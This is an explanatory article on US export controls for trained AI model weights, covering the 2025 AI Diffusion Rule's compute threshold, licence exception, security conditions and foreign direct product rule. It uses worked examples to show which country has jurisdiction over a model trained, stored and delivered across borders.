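# Export controls on AI model weights and the question of which country has jurisdiction over a trained model

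## What are model weights, and how does a country claim jurisdiction over them?

Export controls on AI model weights require a company to get a government's permission before it sends a trained AI model abroad. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Together with the model's design and code, they are enough to run a copy of it. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, put the weights of the most advanced closed models on its control list. It never enforced the control, and it removed them from the list in November 2026. Between those dates, the Commerce Department had used a different legal tool against two models of the US company Anthropic, and China had published a draft of its own.

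Any such measure needs a legal basis for the country's jurisdiction over the model. Jurisdiction over a machine tool is usually easy to establish, because one factory builds it and it is in only one place at a time. Jurisdiction over a trained model is harder to establish, because one company can train it in Norway, keep copies in Ireland and Japan, and sell its outputs to people in Brazil, all from a head office in California.

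### How training makes the weights

An AI model is a program that performs a long series of mathematical operations on a user's input. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (BIS, 2025), which is the text of the January control, distinguishes the model's architecture from its weights. The architecture is the design and arrangement of the operations, which programmers write into code. The weights are numbers inside those operations that make some results count for more than others. Before training, a model has an architecture and some starting values, and its output is largely meaningless.

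During training, the developer feeds in data, and an algorithm measures how good the model's output is, then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have made the output better. A language model trains mostly by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, puts the number of training examples in the billions or trillions. This first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, post-training, developers adjust the same weights further, for instance by training on a large collection of radiological images or by rewarding answers that people prefer.

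Training a model produces a set of files containing its weights. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes these as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. A footnote in the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the weights are the entire functioning model only when combined with its architecture, so someone who steals the weights alone still needs the architecture. BIS did not expect this to delay anyone for long, since developers often publish basic architectures, and reverse-engineering the rest may be much easier than training new weights. Running a copy also requires suitable chips, though far fewer than training did.

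Developers build in safeguards that stop a chatbot from helping with, say, a biological weapon. BIS noted that having the weights also makes these safeguards easier to remove. This is a large part of why governments worry about the files themselves, and not only about how people use the finished product.

Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and usually sells hosted access, which lets customers use the model over the internet through an app or a programming interface (API) while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Lawyers disagree about whether giving a foreigner hosted access is itself an export.

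### Training, storing and answering

A developer can train a model in one country, while its weights are stored in a second and a computer in a third uses them to answer users. This last step, called inference, can itself involve two countries, because the user who receives the answer may not be in the country where the computer runs a copy of the model.

Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to spread these events across countries. BIS accepted in 2025 that US developers might need to build large clusters of chips abroad, and to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. Customers can also choose, to some extent, where inference happens. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that providers can apply while a model is in use, found that large vendors already offer to keep processing within named regions or data centres, and rated the technique as ready to deploy.

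A model may be trained in more than one place. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes developers linking several data centres for one training job, and notes that different developers sometimes carry out different stages. One company could pre-train a model in one country and another company could post-train it in a second country, and both stages change the weights.

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that a trained model is easy to move between countries, but the legality of training or deploying it may differ from one country to the next. In the paper's example, a developer trains a model on EU residents' personal data, which probably violates the EU's data protection regulation. This raises the question of how a European regulator should treat someone who had no part in the training and only adapts the finished model for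 a local purpose.

### How export control works

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter first checks whether they cover the item. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, they cover everything inside the United States, all items of US origin wherever they are, and certain foreign-made items with a link to US technology. They do not cover technology or software that its owner has published without restricting further distribution, and open-weight models benefit from this exclusion.

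US export regulations can cover an item without requiring a licence for it. The next step is to check the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a code. The code for advanced closed weights was ECCN 4E091. Items that the regulations cover but the list does not mention fall into a residual class called EAR99. Removing an entry from the list therefore ends the licence requirement attached to that entry, but does not by itself end US jurisdiction over the item.

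According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) guidance for new exporters, whether a shipment needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. If a licence is required, an exception may still cover the transaction, often on conditions such as security measures at the receiving end. Otherwise the exporter applies for a licence, and BIS reviews the application under a stated policy that may favour approval or denial.

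An item of US origin remains subject to the EAR even after it passes to a second or third foreign owner. A rule on advanced chips that took effect on November 19, 2026 works this way. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, its licence requirement covers later transfers and changes of use, whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. A chip passes from one owner to the next, but model weights can pass from each holder to several others, because a holder can make copies and keep the original.

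Six terms recur throughout this subject. The examples below assume weights for which the United States requires a licence.

| Term | Meaning | Example with weights |
|---|---|---|
| Export | Sending or taking an item out of the United States in any manner | A laboratory in California uploads its weights to a server in Ireland. |
| Reexport | Moving a controlled item from one foreign country to another | The operator of the Irish server copies the weights to Singapore. |
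| In-country transfer | A new user or a new use inside one foreign country | The Irish operator passes the weights to another company in Ireland. |
| Deemed export | Release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States | The laboratory opens its weight files to an engineer in California who is an Indian citizen without US permanent residence. In law this is an export to India. |
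| Foreign direct product rule | A US claim to an item made abroad, because US technology, software or equipment went into making it | A French company trains a model in France on chips that the United States controls, and US law claims the weights. |
| "Is informed" letter | A BIS notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction, with immediate effect | BIS writes to the laboratory that the weights of one named model may not leave the country without a licence. |

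A deemed export requires a "release", which BIS defines as a foreign person inspecting an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or receiving them in an oral or written exchange. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that direct access to weights probably qualifies, so the rule could apply to a developer's own staff. Rozenshtein observes that a control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users of a hosted model, but would affect employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, including some of the researchers a company would need to fix a dangerous flaw.

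Storing model weights on a disk in Dublin may or may not be an export, depending on who can decrypt them. Under BIS's rules, a company that sends or stores unclassified technology abroad has not exported it if the company encrypts it end to end to a set standard, gives no third party the means of decryption and does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. A company that hands over the keys knowing this will release the contents needs the same authorisation as it would to hand over the contents themselves.

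The "is informed" letter is the only procedure in the table, and it is fast because BIS can use it to impose a licence requirement without first publishing a proposal and inviting comments. Rozenshtein notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The law firm Venable (2024) explains that each letter specifies which items or activities need a licence and how BIS will judge applications. A recipient who goes ahead without a required licence violates the EAR. Under the foreign direct product rules, BIS may give the notice orally if it follows up in writing within two working days.

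### Four connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that gives a country jurisdiction. International law recognises several grounds for jurisdiction, and two matter most here. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a study of 775 data centres outside the United States, takes both from a standard American restatement of foreign relations law. Under the territorial principle, a state may govern conduct on its territory or conduct that has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may govern its own people and companies, including what they do abroad. These two principles give four possible connecting factors for a trained model.

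The *place of training* is the location of the chips that computed the weights. The EAR's rule on US origin is similar to this factor, since it bases jurisdiction on where an item came from, and that jurisdiction continues afterwards.

The *place of storage* is where a copy of the weights is currently held. It was central to the 2025 control. BIS described a strategy based on the physical location of weights and large chip clusters, and placed no new restriction on access through apps and APIs.

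The *place of delivery* is where the customer receives the model or its answers. Consumer and copyright law offer the clearest examples of rules that depend on it. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), California's AI laws apply to any company that makes a system available to the state's residents, wherever that company is registered or has its head office. The European Parliament has proposed that EU copyright rules apply when a model enters the EU market, even if it was trained elsewhere. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes this as a condition of market access, though the proposal has no legal force. Both examples protect the people who receive the model or its answers, whereas an export control protects the sender. Export law does consider the destination, but mainly to decide whether a licence is necessary, after some other fact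 has established jurisdiction.

Jurisdiction based on the *developer's headquarters* applies the nationality principle to a company. The EAR already use this principle narrowly by covering certain activities of US persons anywhere in the world, such as work that supports nuclear weapons or missiles.

For a company that trains, stores and sells at home, all four factors point to the same country. They point to different countries once the developer rents computers abroad, as is common. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (ABC News, 2026) describes Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from chips in Southeast Asian data centres, including some in Malaysia. Suppose a Chinese developer rents such chips in Malaysia to train a model, downloads the weights to Shanghai and sells access to customers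 in Indonesia. The model is trained in Malaysia, stored in China (and in Malaysia too, if a copy stays behind) and delivered in Indonesia, while the developer's headquarters are in China. Singapore could also claim jurisdiction over the company that rents out the machines, and the United States over the chips. *Beyond Training* cites researchers who distinguish these layers for computing power in general: the territory where the hardware is located, the nationality of the provider and the nationality of the chip vendor.

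One country's claim does not cancel another's. BIS's regulations state that complying with US requirements does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law, and that complying with foreign law does not relieve anyone of duties under US requirements. A good claim also does not guarantee control, as *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* stresses about data centres. Malaysian officials could enter the building where the training runs, while American officials would have to work through the operator. The chip rule of November 2026 relies on the operator's need for future supplies. Morrison Foerster reports that data centres already providing significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions".

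## What did the 2025 AI Diffusion Rule require before closed weights could leave the United States?

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on January 15, 2025, dealt mostly with advanced chips. For model weights, BIS added one entry to its control list, ECCN 4E091, and required a licence to send anything in that entry to any other country. A developer planning to move weights abroad had to work out whether its model fell within the entry, whether the move counted as an export, and whether an exception covered the recipient. If no exception applied, the developer had to apply for a licence, which BIS intended to refuse for recipients from most of the world.

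The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for the rule in the preamble and set out what exporters had to do in the regulatory text. The two conflict on several details of the weights control, and in those cases the regulatory text normally prevails.

### Which models the entry covered

ECCN 4E091 covered the "parameters" of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, unless the developer had published them. Parameters are the values a model learns in training, including its weights. An operation is a single calculation, such as a multiplication or an addition.

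BIS illustrated how to count operations using one layer of a model, in which each of I inputs connects to each of O outputs, giving N = I × O weights. Processing one piece of training data takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes another 4N, so training on D pieces of data takes 6ND operations. At that rate, a model with one trillion weights would reach 10^26 operations after about 17 trillion pieces of training data, which are words or fragments of words for a language model. Fine-tuning and other later training counted towards the total, but collecting and preparing the data did not.

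BIS used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability. It reasoned that, for a given architecture, more compute tends to produce a better model, and that developers set a compute budget before training begins. It acknowledged that better measures might emerge. BIS set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below it were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation of models, above the threshold, to make dangerous activities significantly easier.

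A count of only the model's own training would have been easy to evade. A developer could use a large model to generate training data, then train a smaller model on it. BIS therefore added a rule for models that used unpublished data from a single other model in more than ten percent of their training operations. The developer also had to count the operations used to generate that data and, if the other model's weights were unpublished too, the operations used to train that model. Suppose a company trains a closed model with 8 × 10^25 operations, then trains a second model with 4 × 10^25, a fifth of them on data generated by the first. The second model counts as at least 1.2 × 10^26 operations and needs a licence, although the larger first model does not.

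Open-weight models were exempt. BIS knew of none trained with more than 10^26 operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks "for now". Its examples of who benefited included small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that build translation tools. It also stated that none of its security guidelines prevented a company from publishing weights on purpose. A laboratory that could not send its weights to one company in India could therefore have published them for everyone, including that company. The exemption's practical effect depends on how good open models have since become.

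The exemption also covered closed models that developers had built from open ones, as long as the extra training stayed below 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 percent of the training operations, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25.) A company could take an open model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, privately train it for another 2 × 10^25, and export the result without a licence, even though the total exceeds 10^26. If it added 4 × 10^25 instead, it would need a licence.

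BIS also designed the threshold to rise as open models improved, reasoning that nobody has an incentive to steal a closed model when a better one is free to download. The rule exempted closed models trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, using the most efficient published methods. An aggregate of widely used benchmarks determined which published model was most advanced. Later gains in efficiency would not lower the threshold.

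The preamble describes this exemption as covering closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the regulatory text compares training operations. Suppose a developer could match the best open model with 3 × 10^26 operations using published methods. Any closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 would then be exempt, even if its developer had secret methods that made it better than the open model. BIS observed that proprietary advances let closed developers get more capability from the same compute, so the exemption could have covered closed models more capable than any open one. To use it, an exporter could ask BIS to classify the model or, once they were available, rely on BIS guidance or a technical opinion from the Energy Department and the AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside the Commerce Department.

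Few models, if any, met the threshold when BIS set it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, estimates that the first in its dataset to exceed 10^26 operations was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating from past trends, Epoch projected around 30 such models by the start of 2027, counting only those it considers notable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with a 5% chance of more than 148. Fewer would have needed a licence, because open-weight models were exempt and the threshold could rise.

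Outsiders also have trouble telling which models exceed the compute threshold. When a developer does not report training details, Epoch AI estimates the compute from the model's benchmark scores. BIS would have relied largely on developers to count their own operations correctly.

### Which movements counted

The licence requirement applied to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Sending weights abroad counted as an export even without a sale or a change of owner, so a laboratory that copied weights from California to its own data centre in Frankfurt exported them to Germany.

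The rule on deemed exports could have applied to a laboratory's own foreign staff in California. BIS waived the licence requirement for a company's "permanent regular employees" of any nationality, provided that the company or its ultimate parent had its headquarters in the United States or one of 18 partner countries. A Chinese citizen on the permanent staff of a US laboratory could therefore work on weights that the laboratory could not have sent to China without a licence. The waiver spared laboratories much of the difficulty with foreign researchers that Rozenshtein describes. The preamble extends the waiver to anyone such a company employs, but the regulatory text is narrower and may exclude temporary staff and outside contractors.

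Storing encrypted weights abroad could fall outside the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security listed weights as a form of technology, so the EAR's exclusion for end-to-end encrypted technology in *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* also covered them. The sender and the recipient may be the same person, so a laboratory could send an encrypted backup to itself. Data that only passes through a country on the internet does not count as stored there.

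The provision for encrypted storage allowed a laboratory to keep backups abroad, except in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. It did not help a laboratory that wanted to serve customers from a foreign data centre, because it protects stored technology only while it remains encrypted, and a computer has to decrypt the weights to answer a user.

Weights could also change hands inside the United States and leave afterwards. Suppose a US cloud company trains a model above the threshold for the American subsidiary of an Indian company and hands over the finished weights. The handover is not an export, because both companies are American, but the subsidiary could then send the weights to its parent. BIS listed this as a red flag, a warning sign that a company has to look into. The cloud company was to ask whether its customer meant to export the weights. If so, the cloud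 company had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that it could otherwise be aiding and abetting a violation.

### Who could receive weights without a licence

BIS made one exception for closed weights, License Exception AIA (Artificial Intelligence Authorization). It depended on a list of 18 foreign partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. The list also included the United States so that American companies' foreign operations qualified. BIS chose places whose governments had taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and whose companies were likely to use advanced models in ways that served shared interests.

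The recipient's headquarters mattered more than its location. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the exception was available to entities if they or their ultimate parent were headquartered in a "Tier 1" country, the law firm's term for a place on the list. Such an entity could receive weights anywhere except Macau and Country Group D:5, which includes mainland China and Hong Kong, according to Morrison Foerster. A Canadian company's data centre in Brazil could therefore qualify, but a Brazilian company could not qualify by putting its data centre in Canada.

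BIS required chip recipients to sign a certificate about how they would use the chips. Recipients of weights needed no certificate, but they had to keep the weights in a facility that met a set of security conditions. The regulatory text applies these conditions to every use of the exception for weights, even in a partner country. Elsewhere in the document, however, BIS described the conditions as a safeguard for places with a heightened risk of diversion. For data-centre companies with advance approval to receive chips, it imposed the conditions only on weights stored outside the listed countries. A laboratory with a data centre in Japan therefore could not have been sure that the conditions did not apply there.

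### How BIS would have judged an application

A developer that could not use the exception could apply for a licence. For most recipients, BIS announced a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless the application gave it good reason not to. BIS reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist organisation the model's full capabilities permanently, and that it would struggle to stop the files from spreading further because ordinary computers can copy and send them.

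The document gives three different accounts of who faced this presumption. The regulatory text applies it to end users that are headquartered outside the listed countries or whose ultimate parent is. One passage of the preamble applies it to all destinations outside the listed countries, with a presumption of approval for destinations within them. Another passage applies it to every application involving the most advanced weights.

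The difference between the regulatory text and the preamble would have mattered to a US laboratory whose data centre in Mumbai did not meet the security conditions. BIS would have presumed denial of the laboratory's licence application under either passage of the preamble, but not under the regulatory text, because the laboratory had its headquarters in the United States.

### What secure storage meant

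BIS took the storage conditions from its guidelines for data-centre companies seeking advance approval to receive large numbers of chips. Three paragraphs of those guidelines applied to weights under License Exception AIA.

The first covered the building and its computer systems. The facility had to meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. BIS prohibited windows in server areas and required either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time.

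The second deals with theft over a network. The weights had to be on dedicated devices that no other organisation used. The operator had to work out the rate at which each interface with direct or indirect access to the weights needed to send data for its legitimate purpose, and limit the interface to that rate. If someone could extract the weights through the interface within six months at the permitted rate, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined API.

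Under the six-month test, the requirement would have applied to most interfaces of any practical use. If a model's weights fill two terabytes, a connection that sends about 127 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet connection, could carry all of them out in six months.

The third paragraph required the operator to have a plan to vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems, and a programme to detect insiders who might steal or misuse what they could access. The operator could not give unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of Macau or an arms-embargoed country. People who had worked for companies from those places needed extra vetting. These access rules were in one respect stricter than the waiver for employees in the United States. A US laboratory could let a former Chinese civil servant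 on its permanent staff work on the weights in California, but could not give the same person unescorted access to a data centre in Dublin that held them under the exception.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until January 15, 2026 to comply with these three paragraphs. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that the exceptions took effect immediately so that companies able to move quickly could use them. Neither deadline had any practical effect, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed it.

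### Why BIS controlled where the weights were

BIS wanted foreigners to be able to use advanced American models, but it also wanted the models to be hard to steal. It expected large benefits from foreign use, including applications that US companies would not have thought of. It also wanted American developers to stay ahead, which could mean storing models near their foreign customers. BIS would have lost these benefits by banning foreign use, and some of them by banning all foreign storage.

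The danger BIS described came mainly from possession of the files, which makes the developer's safeguards easier to remove. When a customer uses the model through an API, the safeguards stay in place and the developer can close the customer's account, whereas nobody can recall a stolen file. BIS thought every copy abroad added some risk of theft, even in an allied country with good export controls.

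The control on weights was also meant to complement the controls on chips. BIS reasoned that a hostile government might reconstruct a model's architecture but could not train weights for it without thousands of advanced chips. Both controls were needed because such a government could otherwise steal trained weights or obtain the chips to train its own.

Another reason was that if the newest weights spread abroad slowly and under supervision, BIS and the developers would have time to learn what each generation of models could do and prepare safeguards before copies were widespread.

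For these reasons BIS placed no new restriction on apps and APIs. Its guidelines for approved data-centre companies explicitly allowed them to rent out chips for inference and offer API access to models. BIS would prohibit this only if it imposed equivalent restrictions on computers inside the United States. The policy relied heavily on developers' safeguards, because a user in a country that could not receive the weights could still ask the model for help. The rule did not require the developer to identify that user.

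The rule's text relied just as much on corporate nationality as on physical location, although BIS described its strategy as based on location. Location determined whether an export had taken place, and the recipient's headquarters usually determined whether that export needed a licence. A building in Mumbai could be an acceptable place for weights if an American company owned it, but not if an Indian company did.

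### Copying weights to Japan, India and China

Suppose a US laboratory has trained a closed model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and no open model is good enough to raise the threshold that far. The laboratory wants to copy the weights to a data centre it owns abroad and use them there to answer customers' queries.

Copying the weights to a data centre in *Japan* is an export, so the worldwide licence requirement applies. The laboratory can use License Exception AIA without applying for anything, because its headquarters are in the United States and the destination is neither Macau nor a country under an arms embargo. On the stricter reading of the exception, the data centre must also meet the storage conditions.

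The result is the same in India, although it is not a partner country, because the exception depends on where the laboratory is headquartered. The storage conditions clearly apply here, and if the data centre does not meet them, the laboratory needs a licence. The regulatory text is less clear about a laboratory that rents space in a data centre owned by an Indian company. The exception sets conditions on who obtains the weights and how secure the facility is, but not on who owns the building. By contrast, the guidelines for approved data-centre companies required a company from a listed country to own or operate any facility outside the partner countries.

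In China, the exception is unavailable to everyone, including American companies, so the laboratory needs a licence. Under the preamble, BIS would presume denial, but the regulatory text does not state that presumption for this case, because the end user is American. Even so, BIS seems very unlikely to approve the application, since keeping advanced models out of China was one of the rule's main purposes.

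Changing one fact in the example can change the result:

| Change to the example | Japan | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A local company receives the weights at its own data centre | No licence, if the facility meets the storage conditions | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
| The Tokyo subsidiary of a company from that country receives them | No licence, on the same condition | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial | Licence needed; BIS presumes denial |
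| The laboratory stores only an encrypted backup there and keeps the keys | Not an export | Not an export | An export that needs a licence |
| A customer there uses the model through an API | No new restriction | No new restriction | No new restriction |
| A citizen of that country works on the weights in California as a permanent employee of the laboratory | No licence | No licence | No licence |

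All of these examples begin with weights inside the United States. BIS also claimed authority over some weights that had never been there, if a developer had trained them abroad on chips subject to US export rules.

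## How could US law follow a model that was trained abroad?

BIS used a foreign direct product rule to extend its licence requirement beyond weights from the United States to those trained abroad on controlled chips. Otherwise, a developer could easily have avoided the requirement by renting a data centre in Norway, training its model there and sending the weights wherever it liked.

The US claim to jurisdiction rested on where the technology behind the chips came from. It could therefore cover a model that a foreign company trained, stored and delivered abroad, even though none of the four connecting factors pointed to the United States.

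### What the rule covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security added the rule to section 734.9 of the EAR, as paragraph (l). Weights trained abroad became subject to the EAR if they met three conditions:

- They fell within ECCN 4E091, so they were closed and above the compute threshold.
- A "complete plant" or a "major component" of a plant outside the United States had produced them.
- That plant or component was itself subject to the EAR and belonged to one of nine entries on the control list. It did not matter whether it had been made in the United States.

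The word "plant" comes from older rules about factories. In this rule it meant, in effect, a data centre, and BIS said that the chips, servers and other equipment in the nine entries would count as the plant's major components.

The best known of those entries, ECCN 3A090, covers advanced chips. Its upper tier includes chips that score at least 4,800 on total processing performance, a measure of computing speed, or at least 1,600 if they are also very fast for their size. The rule cited the whole entry, so chips in the lower tier counted too. A chip too slow for any of the nine entries did not count, even if an American company had made it. BIS set no minimum share of the training that had to run on listed chips, so a cluster that mixed listed and unlisted chips would probably have met the test.

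Foreign direct product rules usually have a second part that limits them to certain destinations or parties. This one applied to weights destined for "any location worldwide", regardless of who had trained them or who would receive them.

A note extended the rule to foreign weights that someone had later trained further or modified, such as by fine-tuning or by quantization, which shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely. BIS added that the rule would still apply if this later work was done on unlisted chips. It did not discuss the reverse case, in which a developer trains a model on unlisted chips and fine-tunes it on listed ones. The wording could cover that too, since the listed chips would have produced the final weights.

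For weights that the rule covered, BIS meant the licence requirement, the exception and the review policy to be the same as for weights trained in the United States. (Paragraph (l) actually refers readers to the review policy for chips instead of the one for weights, which looks like a drafting error.)

### From US technology to foreign weights

The United States could reach a foreign model by applying two rules in succession, one to the chip and one to the weights:

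1. **US technology.** A factory in Taiwan makes an advanced chip using design software or manufacturing technology that is subject to the EAR.
2. **The chip.** A separate foreign direct product rule, in paragraph (h), makes the chip subject to the EAR. That rule covers chips made directly with certain listed technology or software. It also covers chips from a factory whose main equipment was made with such technology from the United States.
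3. **The foreign cluster.** A Norwegian company buys thousands of these chips and installs them in its data centre. They remain subject to the EAR after the sale.
4. **The weights.** A customer uses the cluster to train a closed model above the threshold. Under paragraph (l), the weights are subject to the EAR because listed chips produced them.

The second step depended on another change BIS made in the same document. Until then, this part of the chip rule had applied only to chips bound for certain groups of countries, which did not include close US partners such as Norway. A chip made in Taiwan and sent straight to Norway could therefore have been outside US jurisdiction, and so could any weights trained on it. BIS closed this gap by replacing the country groups with the word "worldwide".

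BIS thought that training a model above the threshold required advanced chips or related equipment. It had also found that many foreign organisations training advanced models, or planning to, used chips made directly with US technology. If it was right on both points, the rule would have covered a large share of the world's most advanced closed models, including those of companies with no American owners, staff or customers.

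### A Brazilian model trained in Norway

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule as published. In June 2025, a Norwegian cloud company receives listed chips made in Taiwan with US technology. On September 1, a developer headquartered in São Paulo rents them with BIS authorisation. Training ends on December 15 after 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The developer keeps the weights private, and no open model is good enough to raise the threshold. On January 12, 2026, the developer copies the weights to its own servers in São Paulo.

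Copying the weights from Norway to Brazil is a reexport, so it needs a US licence. License Exception AIA is unavailable because the developer is not from a partner country, and BIS would presume denial for the same reason. The developer could have designed the model, paid for the computing and complied with Norwegian and Brazilian law, and still lacked US permission to take its own weights home.

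It might have needed a licence even earlier. BIS described cloud training as a service in which the provider transfers the finished weights to the customer. By that description, the handover in Norway in December could count as an in-country transfer. Access by the developer's own staff might also have needed a licence, because showing controlled technology to a Brazilian engineer in Norway can count as a "deemed reexport" to Brazil, and the waiver for permanent employees did not cover Brazilian companies.

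The table changes one fact at a time and leaves the rest of the example as it was.

| Change to the example | Does the rule cover the weights? | Is a US licence needed to send them? |
|---|---|---|
| The chips are too slow for any of the nine entries | No | No |
| The chips were made without US technology, software or equipment | No | No |
| Training takes only 8 × 10^25 operations | No | No |
| The developer publishes the weights | No | No |
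| The developer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters in Canada | Yes | No, if the servers in São Paulo meet the storage conditions |
| The developer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in China | Yes | Yes; BIS presumes denial |
| The weights go to the developer's data centre in Toronto | Yes | Yes; BIS presumes denial under the regulatory text |
| The weights go to a data centre in Shanghai | Yes | Yes; BIS presumes denial |
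| The weights go to a data centre in Texas | Yes | No, but sending them on to Brazil would be an export that needs one |
| The developer fine-tunes the model on unlisted chips before sending it | Yes | Yes; BIS presumes denial |

US jurisdiction over the weights depends on the chips and the model. The location of the developer's headquarters and the destination of the weights affect whether the developer needs a licence, but not whether the US has jurisdiction. The Canadian developer can send its weights to São Paulo without applying for a licence, but because the weights are still subject to the EAR, it would still have to check separate restrictions on particular uses and recipients.

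Changing the chips would have been harder than it appears from the table. A chip designed by a Chinese company could still fall under US jurisdiction, because the chip rule also covers chips made in a foreign factory whose main equipment derives from US technology. To be sure of avoiding the rule, a developer would have needed to know how its supplier's factory was equipped, or to train on chips below the performance limits. With slower chips, it would have had to use more of them or train for longer.

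As with weights trained in the United States, publishing the weights was the simplest way to avoid US export controls, but the developer would have lost control over who used the model.

### What chip buyers had to promise

A file of weights doesn't have to contain a record of the chips that computed it, so if the Brazilian developer had copied its model home, BIS might never have found out. The companies that owned the chips were easier to supervise because they needed American technology and knew who their customers were. BIS gave them two kinds of responsibility, one of which applied before training began.

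License Exception AIA required chip buyers in partner countries to certify, among other things, that they would get permission from BIS before renting out the chips to certain customers for training models covered by ECCN 4E091. The requirement applied to customers that were located outside the partner countries or had their headquarters or ultimate parent outside them. The Norwegian company in the example therefore needed authorisation for the rental. Without it, the company would have had to turn the Brazilian developer away, and the weights would not have been produced.

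The certificate had stricter location rules than the exception for weights. A Canadian company's subsidiary in Brazil could not have rented the Norwegian chips to train a controlled model without permission, because Brazil was not a partner country. But it could have received the finished weights of such a model in Brazil without a licence if it stored them securely.

The preamble and the certificate also describe the forbidden rental differently. In the preamble, the buyer promises not to provide access "sufficient to train" a controlled model, while in the certificate it promises not to provide access "for training" one. Suppose the Brazilian developer splits a training job between data centres in Norway and Denmark, neither of which supplies enough computing to reach the threshold alone. The preamble's wording might permit both rentals, while the certificate's would forbid them. If a customer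 instead rented an enormous cluster to simulate the weather, the preamble's wording might forbid the rental and the certificate's would permit it. The buyer would have signed the certificate's wording, but that wording required it to know what its customer was doing.

Each buyer signed once, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS only if the buyer was receiving chips with a combined performance score of at least 253 million. That equals about 53,000 chips with a score of 4,800 each, or a smaller number of faster chips.

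The promise also covered only chips bought under this exception, so a data centre that already had enough other chips could have rented those out without breaking it. The promise did not prevent the owner from renting chips to a Brazilian company to train smaller models or run finished ones.

### What cloud providers had to ask

The second responsibility came from the red flag about training models for foreign customers, which BIS placed in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. The preamble discusses only cloud providers in the United States that serve American subsidiaries of foreign companies, but the text of the red flag is broader. It applies to anyone who provides computing services to help train a controlled model for a company from outside the partner countries, wherever the provider or the customer is located.

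The Norwegian cloud company fits this description, so BIS would have expected it to ask about the Brazilian developer's plans for the weights. Even if the company never handled the weights, it had a reason to ask because BIS had warned about aiding and abetting a violation.

ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* warned that the red flag could amount to a "vast expansion of the EAR" to AI training services, depending on how the incoming Trump administration treated it. The warning mainly concerned services sold inside the United States to American subsidiaries of foreign companies, such as renting a computer in Texas to a company in Texas, which does not send anything abroad.

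The red flag did not require a licence for the rental itself, but it could still have placed a considerable burden on providers. A provider would have had to trace each large customer's ultimate parent and estimate whether a training job would exceed the threshold, perhaps before the customer knew. The provider would also have had little way to check a customer's assurance that the weights would stay where they were.

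### Did the United States have a good enough claim?

No American takes part in training the Brazilian model in Norway. Norway has a claim to jurisdiction based on territory and Brazil has one based on nationality, but neither government's approval would have replaced a US licence.

The rule also limited what companies from partner countries could do with their own models. A French company that trained a closed model in Lyon on listed chips, for example, would have needed a US licence to install a copy on an Indian bank's servers, and BIS would have reviewed the application with a presumption of denial. Even if France had approved the sale, it would have been unlawful under US law without that licence.

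BIS replied that someone who obtained the weights could use them to plan a chemical attack or build AI agents for cyberattacks, and that this risk applied "with equal force" to weights produced abroad with US technology. This explains why the United States would care about foreign models, but not why the use of US technology should give it authority over them. The rule did not cover models trained entirely on chips with no American connection, which could be just as dangerous.

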